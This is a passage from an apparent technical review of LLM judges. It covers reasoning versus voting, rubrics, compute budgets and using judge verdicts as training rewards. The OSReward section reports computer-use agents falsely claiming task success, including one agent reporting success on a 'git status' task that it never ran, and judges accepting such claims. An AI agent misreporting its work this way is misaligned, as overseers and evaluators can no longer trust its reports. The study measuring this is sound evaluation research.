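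Reasoning sometimes improves preference judgments. The human labels in PandaLM Test, a set of human-written prompts and responses, reflect qualities such as clarity and formality. Reasoning raised the smaller judge's agreement with those labels from 70.3% to 72.9% and the larger judge's from 76.7% to 78.8%.

Training a judge to reason can make it worse at assessing criteria separately. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested models that judge text about images, asking them to compare two responses on one criterion at a time. One response might be more accurate and the other more vivid, so the right verdict depends on the criterion. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models worse at recognising such trade-offs and no better at judging reasoning tasks. Extra computation at test time helped o4-mini, the strongest judge, the most and had inconsistent effects on the others. Even the best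 judges were right on every criterion for only about a third of the open-ended items.

### Examples, reference answers and rubrics

A judge may also fail because it lacks information. Jayarao and colleagues tried several additions to the prompt of Qwen3 judges with thinking turned off, and compared them with turning it on. They added three to seven solved examples, an answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or a rubric for the type of item. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, with gains and costs averaged over RewardBench's four sections:

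| Method | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | | 1× |
| 3 examples | 65.5% | 90.6% | 80.7% | +3.1 | 3.7× |
| 5 examples | 68.9% | 91.4% | 79.7% | +4.2 | 5.8× |
| 7 examples | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | +4.5 | 8.2× |
| Reference answer | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | +6.2 | 1.4× |
| Rubric | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | +4.9 | 1.3× |
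| Several judgments combined | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | +0.9 | 3× |
| Thinking | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | +10.5 | 1.8× |

Thinking gives the largest average gain and takes less than twice the computation. The additions that need the least computation give the next largest gains, although the computation figure for the reference answer presumably leaves out what Claude used to write it. Combining judgments gives the smallest gain, which suggests that few of this model's errors were random.

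Safety is the exception, with the rubric beating thinking by 7.6 points for this model and by 12.8 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The rubric describes what a proper refusal contains and penalises refusing a harmless request. A judge can't work out a developer's policy by reasoning about the responses, and taking more votes only applies the judge's own standard again. Stating the developer's standard corrects this systematic error.

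The smallest model is an exception to Jayarao and colleagues' conclusion that rubrics work best for safety at every size. The rubric lowered that model's safety score from 47.8% to 44.0%, while seven examples raised it to 58.0%. Perhaps a model with 0.6 billion parameters can copy a pattern more easily than apply a list of rules.

That model also scored below 50% on hard chat, with or without thinking. Because every pair appeared in both orders, a judge that always picked the first response would have scored 50%. The model therefore tends to prefer the worse response, perhaps because these items contain attractive wrong answers. Extra votes would reinforce this tendency wherever it is strong.

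Thinking also made the 4-billion-parameter judge's verdicts depend less on irrelevant features. When Jayarao and colleagues swapped the order of the responses, the judge kept its choice 91.3% of the time with thinking and 83.4% without it. Consistency improved most on reasoning items, from 76.4% to 96.4%, and did not improve on ordinary chat. When they made the worse response longer, thinking raised consistency from 73.9% to 83.5%. In these cases, thinking reduced systematic errors that would remain if the judge voted many times with the responses in the same order.

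### Ten tokens or 8,192

Even on maths, more reasoning sometimes makes a judge less accurate. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and another model's solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. It could write up to 10 tokens in one setting, enough only for a verdict, and up to 8,192 in the other. Three models always reason first and cannot finish in 10 tokens, so the comparison covers the other 13.

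| Judge | Test | 10 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM-Plus (school maths) | 96.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH (competition maths) | 91.3% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ARC-Easy (science) | 69.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM-Plus | 97.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | WinoGrande (common sense) | 71.4% | 94.6% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | GSM-Plus | 97.0% | 90.3% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | WinoGrande | 93.9% | 92.7% |

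Eight of the 13 judges did better with the short budget across the maths tests, and eight did better with the long budget across the general tests. A judge can do both, as Qwen3-4B did, so averaging over all the tests would hide most of the effect.

The results on maths don't contradict the large gains from reasoning on RewardBench and PPE, because the maths judges had the reference answer. They only had to compare two final answers, which takes very little work, whereas a judge without a reference must find the answer or the mistake itself. Long reasoning gives a small model many chances to misread a step and reject a correct solution, which is consistent with the general account of overthinking.

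Part of the drop may also come from the scoring. In the short prompt, the judge was told to look only at the final answer, and the labels came from an automatic check of that answer. A long judgment that rejects a solution for a faulty step therefore counts as wrong when the final answer is correct. Rejecting the solution could be the better judgment if the aim is to reward sound reasoning.

It is less clear why reasoning helps so much on WinoGrande, where the task is to work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to. Laddha and colleagues attribute the gain to how hard it is to resolve the reference in ten tokens. But the judge already has the right answer, so some of the gain may come from having room to work out which option the written solution chose.

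Some of the remaining errors are probably in the labels. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, four strong judges (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning) all score between 79.2% and 79.8%, whichever budget they use. The judges are given the correct option, so they are unlikely to level off at the same score by chance. If the automatic check mislabels about a fifth of the items, for instance by misreading the solution's final answer, neither longer reasoning nor more votes can raise the score much further.

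Wrong labels may also explain why voting helped so little. Laddha and colleagues tried every panel of three from the five best judges, and the best panel scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for Phi-4 alone. The judges may share some real mistakes, but judges who answer correctly would also all be marked wrong whenever the label is wrong.

Grading quality on a scale gave a different ranking. Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning share a base model, but only Phi-4-Reasoning was trained to reason at length. On 80 conversations from MT-Bench, the rank correlation with the reference scores was 0.22 for Phi-4 and 0.57 for Phi-4-Reasoning. On SummEval, a set of summaries scored by humans, Phi-4 did better, with 0.52 to Phi-4-Reasoning's 0.48. The MT-Bench reference scores came from two much larger language models, so a high correlation there may partly reflect a similar style of judging rather than closer agreement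 with people.

### What remains for strong judges

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of agents that operate computers and phones. For each attempt at a task, the judge sees the written history of the agent's actions and reasoning and the last five screenshots, then decides whether the agent succeeded. People labelled all 1,019 attempts, and the best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 89.7% of them.

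Extra thinking raised accuracy for every model the study tried it on:

| Judge | Change in thinking | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Off to on | 2.83 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Off to on | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Extra-high to maximum | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Extra-high to maximum | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium to extra-high | 1.37 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that thinking helps less as judges get stronger. The gain for Claude Opus 4.6 is only about four records. But both Claude models started at an extra-high thinking setting, so their small gains show that extra thinking adds little when a model already thinks at length. The gains don't show how well these models would judge without thinking. GPT-5.5 is about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.6, but it gained more than three times as much from a larger increase in thinking.

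Even strong judges make some random errors. Rerunning a judge on the same records at temperature 0.7 changed 6 to 9% of its verdicts, while its overall accuracy stayed about the same. These changes largely cancel out in a benchmark score, but they matter more in training, where each verdict becomes a reward.

Most of the errors are systematic. Judges wrongly accepted failures three times as often as they wrongly rejected successes, and accepting an unfinished task accounted for two-thirds of all errors. In one case, the task required the agent to run "git status", and the agent's own report of success was accepted even though the command never appeared in the terminal. The judges relied heavily on such reports. Removing the written history changed 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, so the text is useful even though it can mislead.

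On a subset of 284 especially deceptive or confusing records, the best accuracy fell to 69.7%, and Qwen3-VL-30B recognised only 1.5% of the failures. If a judge accepts nearly every false claim of success, repeated sampling produces almost no correct verdicts on those claims to aggregate.

A majority vote of three strong judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone. Yet on 99% of the records, at least one judge in the pool was right. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that the difficulty is knowing which judge to trust.

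The 99% figure is less promising than it sounds, because there are only two possible verdicts and most of the figure comes from two judges with opposite biases. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 99.8% of the successful attempts and GPT-5.2 rejected 92.2% of the failed ones, so at least one of them is right on more than 95% of records. To use this, a system would need to know which judge to believe on each record, which is nearly as hard as judging the record itself.

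Training can reduce the bias more directly. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on judgments where strong judges agreed. They then applied GRPO mainly to false successes that the model misjudged with greedy decoding but sometimes got right when sampled. Accuracy rose from 76.7% to 86.1% on the full set and from 39.4% to 60.2% on the hard set. Responses were limited to 512 tokens during GRPO, so the improvement did not depend on very long reasoning.

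### Where repeated votes still help

Strong judges gain more from voting on some other tasks. In the study of written requirements by Peng and colleagues, the records of coding agents averaged 49,400 tokens, and the evidence for one requirement could be spread across many tool calls. A judge may miss one of them in one attempt and find it in the next, which is the kind of random error that voting reduces. The table shows how many points repeated votes added on these records, compared with a single sampled verdict:

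| Judge | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.6 | −0.1 | −3.6 |

All six judges had thinking turned on, so these gains from voting came on top of long reasoning. On research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens, no judge gained more than 1.2 points from any number of votes.

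The differences between judges are uncertain. Peng and colleagues ran this test on a fifth of the benchmark, which would contain only about 29 unmet coding requirements. The score gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet requirements and to each of four categories, so one unmet coding requirement can move a judge's score by nearly two points.

The decline for GPT-OSS-120B fits the earlier account of easy and hard items. Across nine runs, the model was usually right on 80.2% of the requirements and usually wrong on the other 19.8%. On the second group, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and zero with nine. The zero is guaranteed because the same nine runs defined the groups, but the drop from one vote to five shows how adding votes can make a systematic error more consistent.

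The two studies of strong judges found similar overlap in the judges' errors but describe it very differently. Sun and colleagues stress that judges fail on the same records, while Peng and colleagues call the overlap surprisingly low. Sun and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of about 0.71 between top judges. If two judges are each right 89.5% of the time, this implies that both are wrong on about 3% of records, or about a fifth of the records that either gets wrong. Peng and colleagues found an overlap of 16 to 21%.

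On the coding records, scores fell by about 20 to 35 points for five of the judges when one call covered five requirements instead of one. On research reports, scores fell by no more than two points with four requirements per call. Breadth within one judgment, as in Mix-GRM, may therefore suit short responses better than long records where each criterion needs its own search.

Changing the instructions affected some judges more than voting did. Telling them to accept a requirement only if the agent had explicitly and completely met it raised scores on coding records by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 8.5 for GPT-OSS-120B. These judges had probably been too lenient, and taking more votes would only repeat that error. But the same instruction lowered Kimi K2.6's score by 9.2 points, so a developer needs labelled examples to find out whether a judge is too lenient or too strict before trying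 to correct it.

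## How should a fixed budget be spent, and can the two be combined?

Taking several votes from a judge that reasons at length is usually slightly more accurate than using one long judgment, but each extra vote takes as much computation as the first. That computation is often better used on a larger judge or more candidate answers.

### Tokens, waiting time and memory

Two judges that write the same number of tokens can differ in how much computation they need, how long they take and how much memory they occupy. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, give a formula for the computation. In each layer of a transformer, every token takes about 8d² + 4dm operations, where d is the width of the model and m is the inner width of its feed-forward part. Attention to the t tokens before it takes about 4dt more. The two amounts are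 equal when:

$$t = 2d + m$$

For Llama 3.1-8B, d is 4,096 and m is 14,336, so attention takes as much computation as everything else only when about 22,500 tokens precede the one being generated. In a judgment of 1,800 tokens that follows a 1,000-token prompt, attention adds about 8% to the computation. In a judgment of 16,000 tokens after the same prompt, it adds about 40%, so that judgment takes roughly 30% more computation than sixteen judgments of 1,000 tokens each. The sixteen short judgments lose this advantage if the system processes the prompt again for every vote, because that nearly doubles their computation.

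The difference in waiting time is much larger. At each step of generation, the hardware reads the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve many votes at once. Sixteen parallel votes of 1,000 tokens therefore take little longer than one, while a single judgment of 16,000 tokens takes about sixteen times as long. However, the votes can't be counted until the slowest judgment finishes, and on a busy server they compete with other users' requests.

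As it writes, the model also stores data for every earlier token in a key-value cache. For Llama 3.1-8B, this takes about 128 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, so the long judgment and the sixteen parallel ones both fill about 2 gigabytes by the end. The long judgment occupies that memory for much longer. If memory is short, the votes can run in smaller batches, but the long judgment cannot be split.

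### What votes add to a judge that reasons at length

Voting improved both sizes of RRM, the long-reasoning judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, and both sizes of J1, whose judgments are shorter:

| Judge | Test | One judgment | With votes | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | RewardBench | 82.2% | 84.8% | 16 |
| RRM-32B | RewardBench | 91.2% | 91.9% | 16 |
| RRM-7B | PPE, three correctness tests | 70.3% | 72.4% | 5 |
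| RRM-32B | PPE, three correctness tests | 80.7% | 81.7% | 5 |
| RRM-7B | Choosing the best of 32 answers | 66.8% | 68.2% | 5 |
| RRM-32B | Choosing the best of 32 answers | 77.4% | 79.7% | 5 |
| J1-Llama-8B | PPE, both parts | 59.8% | 61.3% | 32 |
| J1-Llama-70B | PPE, both parts | 69.6% | 70.4% | 32 |

Most of these gains are small for their cost. RRM-32B needed sixteen times the computation to gain 0.7 points on RewardBench.

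On the PPE tests, one judgment from a larger model was a better use of computation than five votes from a smaller one. RRM-32B scored 80.7% with a single judgment, while RRM-7B scored 72.4% with five votes. The two options take about the same amount of computation if both models write judgments of similar length.

RRM-32B gained more from five votes when it chose among 32 answers (2.3 points) than when it compared two (1.0 point). One likely reason is that small improvements compound over the five rounds of the knockout tournament used for the 32 answers. A lone correct answer has to win every round, so it survives 59% of the time if its chance of winning each round is 90%, and 62% of the time if that chance is 91%. Voting also raised RRM-7B's score on MATH from 82.0% to 86.1%, but its score on GPQA fell slightly, from 49.2% to 49.0%.

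The largest gain came from averaging the scores of a pointwise judge. Whitehouse and colleagues raised the 70-billion-parameter pointwise J1 from 57.8% to 70.0% on PPE by averaging 32 scores for each response. Much of this gain came from breaking ties, which they count as errors. On the correctness part, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 74.8%, but the judge had tied on 13.7% of the pairs before averaging. Breaking those ties at random would have added about seven points, so averaging added about three more. With 32 scores, the pointwise judge was slightly ahead of the pairwise judge with 32 votes, which scored 73.7%. More samples also made the pairwise judge's verdicts depend less on the order of the responses.

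*Reward Reasoning Model* also varied how many tokens a judge could spend thinking. When a judge reached the limit, the system cut off its reasoning and allowed 100 more tokens for the verdict, which had always been enough in earlier runs. Accuracy on RewardBench rose with the limit for judges of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Part of that rise may be because lower limits stopped judges partway through their reasoning, and the judges had not learned to work within a short limit. Neither study fixed a total number of tokens and divided it between length and votes, so the best split remains unknown.

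### Ranking eight responses

*Reward Reasoning Model* tests two ways to use a pairwise judge on more than two responses. The first is a round robin, in which the judge compares every pair of responses and the Elo system from chess converts the wins and losses into ratings. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The second is a knockout tournament, in which responses are paired at random and only the winners advance.

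Comparing every pair of eight responses takes 28 comparisons, while a knockout tournament takes only 7. At about 1,800 tokens per comparison, the average for Think-RM on RM-Bench, comparing every pair uses 50,400 tokens and the knockout uses 12,600. A knockout with five votes per comparison uses 63,000, more than comparing every pair once. The gap between comparing every pair and running a knockout grows with the number of responses. With 32 responses, the first takes 496 comparisons and the second takes 31.

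The knockout is slower, though, because each round has to wait for the one before. With eight responses, it takes three rounds, which generate 5,400 tokens in sequence, while all 28 pairs can be judged in parallel in the time of one 1,800-token judgment.

The study compared the schemes on MATH problems, with eight answers to each from a 7-billion-parameter maths model. The token counts below assume 1,800 tokens per judgment and a full set of pairs for Elo:

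| Scheme | Judgments | Tokens | RRM-7B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout, 1 judgment per pair | 7 | 12,600 | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| Elo, 1 judgment per pair | 28 | 50,400 | 88.5% | 90.3% |
| Knockout, 8 votes per pair | 56 | 100,800 | 88.7% | 90.4% |
| Elo, 8 votes per pair | 224 | 403,200 | 88.8% | 90.5% |

The scheme that uses the most tokens uses 32 times as many as the one that uses the fewest, and gains about half a point. Moving from the smaller judge to the larger one in a plain knockout gains 1.8 points and takes less than five times the computation. Elo probably does slightly better than the knockout because a good response that loses one match to a wrong verdict still has six others, whereas in a knockout it is eliminated.

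Even a perfect judge would have beaten RRM-32B's plain knockout by just 1.7 points on this test, because the eight answers included a correct one for only 91.7% of the problems. Taking the most common of the eight final answers, without a judge, already scored 86.8%.

A pointwise judge needs only one judgment per response. The smaller pointwise J1 typically used 350 tokens per judgment during training. At that length, scoring eight responses once takes 2,800 tokens, and averaging eight scores for each takes 22,400.

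### More answers or more checks?

If the most common answer is already right so often, the tokens that a judge uses might do more good as extra answers. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, tested this by having one model both solve problems and check the solutions. It writes S solutions and checks each one V times, and the solution with the highest average score wins. If a check takes λ times as many tokens as a solution, the total cost, measured in solutions, is:

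$$C(S,V) = S\,(1 + \lambda V)$$

Each check by their trained verifiers takes twice as much compute as generating a solution (λ = 2). Generating eight solutions and checking each one 32 times therefore takes 8 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 520 units of compute, enough to generate 520 solutions and take a simple vote over their final answers.

Earlier comparisons had counted only the solutions. By that count, Llama 3.1-8B with 32 checks per solution matched the vote over answers with a quarter as many solutions. Once Singhi and colleagues included the cost of checking, it needed eight times as much computation to match the vote. Other models showed the same pattern:

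| Model | Test | Computation to match the vote | Best reported gain | Computation for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, trained verifier | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama 3.1-8B, trained verifier | AIME 2024 | 16× | almost double | 256× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained verifier | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama 3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA-Diamond | | 2.5% | 256× |
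| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Checking becomes worthwhile only when extra solutions have nearly stopped helping. For Llama 3.1-8B on MATH, the gains from voting over answers levelled off at about 128 solutions. Checking helped most on hard problems, where the right answer is often in the minority and a vote would miss it. Some of the smaller gains are uncertain, since the GPQA test had only 64 problems and a 2.5% gain is fewer than two of them.

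For larger budgets, Singhi and colleagues measured accuracy for many combinations of S and V, found the best combination at each budget, and fitted a power law. For Llama 3.1-8B on MATH the result is:

$$S_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.57}, \qquad V_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.39}$$

Under the rule, a developer with sixteen times the budget should generate about five times as many solutions and run about three times as many checks on each. The exponents for solutions and checks are 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama 3.3-70B, so the number of solutions should always grow faster than the number of checks per solution. The exact values are less reliable. When V is large, the cost is close to λSV, so the two exponents should add up to about 1, but for Llama 3.3-70B they add up to 1.12. A developer who used them to scale up to a budget sixteen times larger would overspend by roughly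 40%.

### Does a stronger verifier change the answer?

When each check is more accurate, checking solutions becomes worthwhile at a smaller budget. Singhi and colleagues' trained 8-billion-parameter verifier matched the accuracy of the same model given only a prompt, with up to 16 times less computation. In most of their tests, good results required at least 32 checks per solution, which suggests that each check was noisy and that a verifier that reasons carefully might need far fewer.

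Montgomery and colleagues tested such a verifier, Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained to check solutions at length. On AIME 2025, checking 32 solutions once each took over 50% more computation than writing them. A 1.5-billion-parameter scalar verifier, tested for comparison, added only 2% to the computation used to write the solutions.

Picking the solution that the scalar verifier scored highest gave 60.8%, below the 66.6% from a plain vote over 32 answers. Adding up its scores for each distinct final answer, so that both popularity and quality count, gave 68.8%. Such methods, which need little compute, beat Heimdall up to a budget of about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, enough to write some 35 solutions. Above that, two checks per solution from Heimdall did better. This threshold is well below the 128 solutions at which Singhi and colleagues' vote levelled off, although the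 problems and models differ. A stronger verifier therefore seems to become worthwhile at a smaller budget, but a small budget still does more good when most of it goes to solutions.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, argues that no fixed rule works everywhere. Suppose each solution is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts correct solutions with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. The system submits a random accepted solution. With a = τp and s = a + f(1 − p), the probability that N solutions lead to a correct submission is:

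$$P_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

If p is 0.3, τ is 0.9 and f is 0.2, the system succeeds 58% of the time with four solutions and 65% with eight. More solutions can't raise this above 66%, even though at least one of eight solutions is correct 94% of the time. Halving f, the verifier's false acceptance rate, to 0.1 would raise the limit to 79%, so once there are eight solutions, improving the verifier helps much more than adding solutions.

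Repeating the verifier's judgment does not always improve the check. Suppose each judgment on a problem accepts a correct solution 95% of the time and a plausible wrong one 60% of the time. A majority of three raises these rates to 99.3% and 64.8%. The rate for wrong solutions grows by the larger factor, so a smaller share of the accepted solutions is correct. Iyengar found that real language-model judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

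Iyengar's method, SPLIT, estimates these rates from a small labelled sample and then chooses the number of solutions, the models that write them and the number of judgments. Across several problems of this kind, it came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule, including an adaptation of Singhi and colleagues' exponents, lost at least 2.5 points on at least one of them.

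### When more answers make the result worse

The value of Iyengar's formula never falls as N grows, because the system picks at random among the accepted solutions. Choosing the solution with the highest score can do worse. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study this in a simplified setting where each answer is a number. The model draws k answers y from a bell curve, and a judge scores each one once by how close it is to the judge's preferred value. The system then picks an answer with probability proportional to e^(score/T). When the temperature T is low, it almost always picks the highest-scoring answer.

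For example, suppose the correct value is 10, the answers average 8 with a standard deviation of 2, and the judge scores answers by how close they are to 13. A single answer has an average squared error of 8. The highest-scoring of five answers is usually near 10, and the error falls to about 2. With twenty answers the error rises to about 4, and with an unlimited number the chosen answer is always 13, for an error of 9. If the judge instead scored answers by how close they are to 10, more answers would always reduce the error.

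Here k is the number of answers, not the number of judgments. Judging the same answers again would not change the result, because the judge's error is systematic and it would prefer 13 each time. Halder and Pehlevan also found a best value of k when a 7-billion-parameter model with a simple prompt judged answers to grade-school maths problems. With a much better judge, the error kept falling almost steadily as k grew. They say these results agree qualitatively with their theory.

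### Spending more on the uncertain items

Giving every item the same number of votes wastes some on easy items. One simple fix is to stop once the remaining votes cannot change the result. In a vote of five, a judge that is right 90% of the time on an item needs 3.3 judgments on average to reach three matching verdicts, and a judge that is right half the time needs 4.1. Taking votes one at a time loses the time saved by running them in parallel, but a system can run three together and add two more only if they disagree. This takes 3.5 judgments on average for the easier item.

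Stopping early saves compute but cannot correct a judge that is consistently wrong, since its votes also agree quickly. Choosing what to check can both save compute and improve accuracy. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), checking every intermediate state of the solutions to MATH-500 problems took 64 verifier calls and gave 45.0% accuracy. Filtering the states before checking them took 54 calls and gave 51.8%. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) addresses the related question of whether the next call should write another candidate or check an existing one.

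Long reasoning can also vary with difficulty. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow a length given in its prompt. If n is the requested length and n_y the actual one, the reward is:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.0003\,|n - n_y|$$

A correct answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7 instead of 1. A second version treats the target as a maximum and gives correct answers a higher reward for staying below it. This version used fewer tokens on easier problems and was about as accurate as a model trained without length control, often with up to half the tokens of the exact-length version.

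At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 points higher than a method that cuts reasoning off at the limit. A judge trained like L1 might therefore lose less accuracy at short budgets than the RRMs did. But Aggarwal and Welleck tested L1 on solving problems rather than judging, and it controlled its length less accurately outside maths, missing the target by 20 to 40%.

To use more computation on hard items, a system first has to identify them. It can estimate difficulty by sampling ten judgments and measuring how far they agree, but by then it has already generated all ten. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the judge's confidence from its internal activations. It trains a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations at the last token, to predict whether the verdict is right. The probe needs only one judgment, so it takes about a tenth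 of the computation of sampling ten.

They measured how far each method's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy, where 0 is perfect. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter J1:

| Benchmark | Probe | Agreement among 10 samples | Confidence stated by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE correctness | 0.018 | 0.144 | 0.074 |
| PPE preference | 0.039 | 0.200 | 0.120 |
| JudgeBench | 0.074 | 0.204 | 0.155 |
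| RewardBench | 0.140 | 0.033 | 0.078 |

Agreement among samples overstated this judge's accuracy, as expected when many of its errors are systematic. The probe did much better on three of the four benchmarks. It was trained on PPE and underestimated accuracy on RewardBench, where judges are right more often.

To divide a budget, the system has to tell wrong verdicts from right ones, which is slightly different from having accurate confidence. For the same J1 model on JudgeBench, the probe gave a randomly chosen right verdict more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across seven judges, the figure ranged from 52% to 71%. A system that sent only the least confident verdicts for a second look would therefore miss many errors. The probe also requires access to the model's activations and a set of labelled verdicts, and a developer may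 have to retrain it whenever the judge changes. Unlike ten votes, the probe cannot change the verdict itself.

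## What happens when the judgments are used to select or train a model?

A benchmark score is an average over fixed pairs of answers. In practice, a judge often has to distinguish between several similar answers to one prompt, and if its verdicts are used as training rewards, the answers change as the model learns. A judge can therefore do well on a benchmark and still be poor at selecting answers or training a model.

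### Picking one answer out of four

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used GPT-5 as a pointwise judge to score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the answers' reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

The first figure is higher because differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. A judge that detects only this difference still reaches a fairly high correlation, but it doesn't help in choosing among four answers to the same prompt.

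Landesberg measures the usefulness of the choice by recovery, the share of the possible gain over a random pick:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

Q is the average reference score of the chosen answers. If four answers have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick averages 0.74, and picking the best answer gains 0.16 over that. A judge that gives all four the same score can only pick at random, so it gains nothing on average. Over the whole test, GPT-5 achieved 21.0% of the possible gain.

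Ties were a large part of the problem. The scale had 101 values, but GPT-5 used only about 20. It gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs, compared with 16.1% for the reference scores. For 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so the choice among them was random.

Five other judges scored answers to a sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation, same prompt | Recovery |
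|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Averaging five sampled scores per answer cut ties for the top score from 99% to 29% of prompts, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Resampling just the top two answers when they were close gave 51.0% accuracy and took 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20. In a separate test, asking the judge to think step by step lowered accuracy from 39% to 35%, though the difference is only about 12 of 300 prompts.

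Direct comparison helped much more when there were only two answers. On 7,000 pairs, it cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. When the judge's scores tied but the reference scores differed, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so it often detected differences in quality that the judge's scores missed.

With four answers, the result reversed. Comparing all six pairs used at least twice as many tokens as scoring each answer once and recovered less, both for GPT-4.1-mini (12.3% against 26.2%) and for GPT-5 (68.6% against 79.8%). These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, and 79.8% is hard to reconcile with the 21.0% in the main test. A developer would have to measure recovery on the actual candidates to know which format works better.

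### Rewards that separate the answers

GRPO depends on the same fine distinctions when it trains a policy, because it compares each answer's reward only with the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt. If all the answers get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small policies on medical and scientific questions. The judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, giving either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10 for each criterion. Ratings produced fewer ties than verdicts in all eight settings. They also led to better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B.

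Yet GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings. Evidently, judgments that were slightly less accurate individually could still make a better reward because they separated more answers. Most of the gains were small, such as a rise from 0.261 to 0.269 on HealthBench, a test of medical advice.

In 12 of 16 settings, policies did best when the judge gave its verdict before its critique. The critique can't have improved a verdict already written, so the cause may be the wording of the prompt. The advantage was largest with a 3-billion-parameter judge, so a short critique written first may also mislead weak judges. The test gives little evidence about judges trained to reason at length.

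### Think-RM's pairwise rewards

GRPO needs a score for each answer, which a pairwise judge doesn't give. Hong and colleagues instead compute the advantage directly from comparisons. The policy generates G answers to a prompt, and the judge compares every pair once. The results form a matrix in which d_ij is positive if answer i is better than answer j, and d_ji = −d_ij. The graded version of Think-RM gives the size of the preference, from 1 to 3.

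If every answer had a score r, each entry would be the difference r_i − r_j. Averaging row i would then give the distance between r_i and the group's average, which is the numerator of GRPO's advantage. The standard deviation can also be written in terms of these differences, so the scores drop out:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_{j} d_{ij}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{G}{2(G-1)}\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}^2}}$$

The published formula also has a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. Here is an example with four answers, the group size that Hong and colleagues used:

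| Answer | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | +1.16 |
| 2 | −2 | | 1 | −1 | −2 | −0.39 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | | −2 | −6 | −1.16 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 2 | | 2 | +0.39 |

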